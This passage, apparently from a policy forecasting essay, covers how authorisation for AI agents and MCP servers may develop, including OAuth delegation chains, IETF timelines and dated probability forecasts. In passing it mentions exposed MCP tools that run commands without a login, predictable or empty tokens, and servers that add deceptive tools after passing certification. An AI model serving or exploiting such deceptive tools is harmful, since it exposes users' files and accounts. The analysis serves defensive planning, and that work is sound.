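The bank receives a request from a program that the user has never heard of. Before paying, it needs to know that the request originated with the user, that each agent was allowed to pass the work on, and that no agent passed on more authority than it had. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth 2.0 handles a single delegation well but has no general way to verify a chain of delegations.

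An OAuth token can already carry two fields, one identifying the user and the other the program acting for them. George Fletcher said at a working group meeting in June 2026 that agents needed something more capable than those two fields (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). In *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose recording every handover inside the token, in a form the receiving service can verify. The bank could then see the travel assistant, the hotel agent and the payment agent, and reject the request if any step had widened the permissions.

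Even a reliable chain would not cap total spending. If the travel assistant lets four agents spend £300 each, every payment is below the user's £800 limit, but together they could spend £1,200. Somebody has to keep a running total across agents that may belong to different companies. Surapani and colleagues also list limits on such combined effects among the main gaps.

The IETF has at least accepted the work. Its steering group approved the OAuth group's new charter in June, and the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026) commits the group to developing ways to authorise agents that act across several organisations. But the participants disagree about the foundation. Hardt told the June meeting that OAuth lacked the right foundation for what agents need, and that his AAuth had three deployments, with four more on the way. Pieter Kasselman distinguished short-term additions to OAuth from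 infrastructure replacements that would take "nearly a decade".

Earlier groups began with a narrower problem, so the end of 2031 is a more realistic limit for the delegation standard than August 2029. This difference should have little effect on the shut-offs, because most existing MCP servers without a login do not need a solution for chains of agents to add a login.

### Software written and attacked faster with AI

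The June meeting suggests that AI helps much more with drafting rules than with agreeing on them. Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort recent IETF drafts about agents and delegation. It found 32 from the previous six months, which was still more than Fletcher could process. Fletcher wondered how many had been deployed and how many were AI-generated, and worried that the same three people might end up doing all the work. Rifaat, one of the chairs, said the group would give priority to documents it had already adopted. AI may therefore delay formal standards by lengthening the queue of drafts.

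AI should speed up replacement. A coding agent can add a login to a server with much less work than a developer needed to rewrite a Twitter program in 2010, although that does not help if the owner has forgotten the server. Attackers can also use AI to find open servers and test them. *Exposed by Design* counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on a server's machine without requiring a login. A large attack on such tools would embarrass the hosts and could bring their deadlines forward, as publicity did at Facebook.

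Bucknall and colleagues point out that people's susceptibility to scams stays fairly stable, while developers update the models behind agents every few months. An update can introduce a new weakness or remove an old one without any change to MCP, so security advice for agents will probably go out of date sooner than advice for OAuth did.

Overall, faster software makes an early shut-off more likely and has little effect on the expected date of a formal standard.

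### Earlier government interest

The EU adopted its bank access directive almost eight years after OAuth 1.0. By contrast, the US standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents 15 months after MCP's launch, and the National Security Agency published guidance on MCP three months later. Otsuka and colleagues list government measures related to AI identity in the EU, China, Japan and Singapore. Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents in January 2026.

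Early interest does not guarantee early rules. Otsuka and colleagues found that none of these five jurisdictions had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent causes harm. The US rule on bank data also shows that a dispute can continue long after a government decides to act.

Purchasing requirements could work faster. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies and large companies could require certified servers for critical work, much as the US government required HTTPS on its own websites. That possibility moves the forecast slightly earlier for companies that sell to such customers, but hardly at all for hobbyists' servers.

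### Dated forecasts

For these forecasts, the major hosts are Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Cursor. A host counts as blocking unauthenticated servers if it refuses to connect to them by default, even if it exempts reviewed public servers or lets users override the block. The forecast about fixed keys covers only Claude Code, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, because developers often set up such keys by hand.

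| Forecast | Expected window | Chance | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP's specification drops automatic registration | September 2027 to September 2028 | 60% | The September 2028 version still includes it |
| At least two major hosts block remote servers without authentication | May 2027 to December 2029 | 55% | Two do so earlier, or fewer than two have done so by the end of 2029 |
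| At least two of the three programming tools refuse fixed keys for remote servers | November 2029 to December 2031 | 40% | Two do so earlier, or fewer than two have done so by the end of 2031 |
| The IETF publishes AIMS, or a replacement for it, as an RFC | September 2027 to December 2029 | 65% | Publication before September 2027, or none by the end of 2029 |
| The IETF publishes a standards-track RFC for delegation through two or more agents | October 2028 to December 2031 | 55% | Publication before October 2028, or none by the end of 2031 |
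| At least 20% of live remote servers still have no authentication | Mid-2028 | 75% | A scan using the same method as Zhou and colleagues finds a lower share |

The first forecast can be properly tested before the others. The Model Context Protocol project has said that it will remove automatic registration in a future version, but not which one. The twelve-month policy rules out removal before late July 2027. If the September 2028 version still includes it, the project will have kept a method with known weaknesses for more than two years after deprecating it, and the later forecast dates will look too early.

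The prediction about fixed keys has a less than even chance of coming true, mainly because hosts may never refuse them. Scheduled jobs, like the hobbyist's Twitter scripts, run with no user present. OAuth's client credentials grant covers such jobs, but a fixed key is easier to set up.

Weak tokens could reduce the benefit of blocking open servers. *Exposed by Design* found that fixed tokens in the cases it reported were often predictable or even empty. An operator could get past a host's block by adding such a token, and an attacker would get in almost as easily as before. The number of authenticated servers would then rise much more than security improved.

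The last forecast follows from the history of HTTPS, which large sites adopted well before most small ones. Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of servers, so reaching 20% in about two years would mean roughly halving that share while the number of servers grows. Free tools and secure defaults could achieve that, but when a host blocks a server, this affects only that host's users, and the server stays open to anyone else who finds it.

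On these figures, the basic rules for one agent using one server should largely settle by the end of 2029. The rules for chains of agents will probably still be changing in 2031.

### The form the rules will take

OAuth 2.0 became safer largely because people removed options from it. FAPI did this for banks, and OAuth 2.1 is doing it for everyone else. MCP's maintainers have begun to do the same by deprecating automatic registration. The next step is likely to be a stricter profile for payments, health records and other sensitive tools, with tokens tied to a key and a single method of client registration. Kasselman and colleagues already refer to FAPI 2.0 as a profile for high-security applications. There is about a 60% chance that the OpenID Foundation or the Agentic AI Foundation will publish a final profile of this kind for agents by the end of 2029.

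Certification should follow, because a profile is more useful when customers can see who has passed its tests. Bucknall and colleagues propose free, automatic certification of MCP servers, and software kits that warn users about uncertified ones. The Linux Foundation's *Schedule* (2026) for its October MCP summit in Toronto already lists an "MCP Associate" certification, but it appears from its title to certify people rather than servers.

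There is about a 60% chance that a public list of servers that have passed a shared authorisation test will appear by the end of 2028. The test would miss many problems specific to agents. For example, a server could pass and then add a deceptive tool the next day.

Large companies are likely to put a gateway between their agents and all their MCP servers. Dhamsania describes Microsoft's version, which rejects any call without a valid token for the right server. A registry also keeps a fixed copy of each approved tool's definition, so the company can investigate any change before agents use the tool. This would catch a weather tool that started asking for a user's files. It would probably not have caught the Postmark copy, because the tool's description could stay the same.

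With a gateway, a company doesn't have to rely on the developer of every server, and the National Security Agency also favours putting controls in front of the servers. But if the gateway stores tokens for many services, an intruder could take them all, as happened at Drift and Klue. Approved lists also have the same drawbacks as administrator approval had for Gmail apps. Even so, there is about a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 at least two of the major hosts will limit business users to administrator-approved servers by default.

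There is about an 80% chance that a major host, such as Claude or ChatGPT, will block unauthenticated servers by default before MCP's specification requires authorisation for every remote server. MCP's maintainers have a good reason to keep authorisation optional for servers that offer public information, but a host can limit that exception to servers it has reviewed. Hosts also have more to lose than the maintainers from bad publicity when an agent leaks a user's files. Developers may therefore find that a host refuses to connect to a server that complies fully with MCP.
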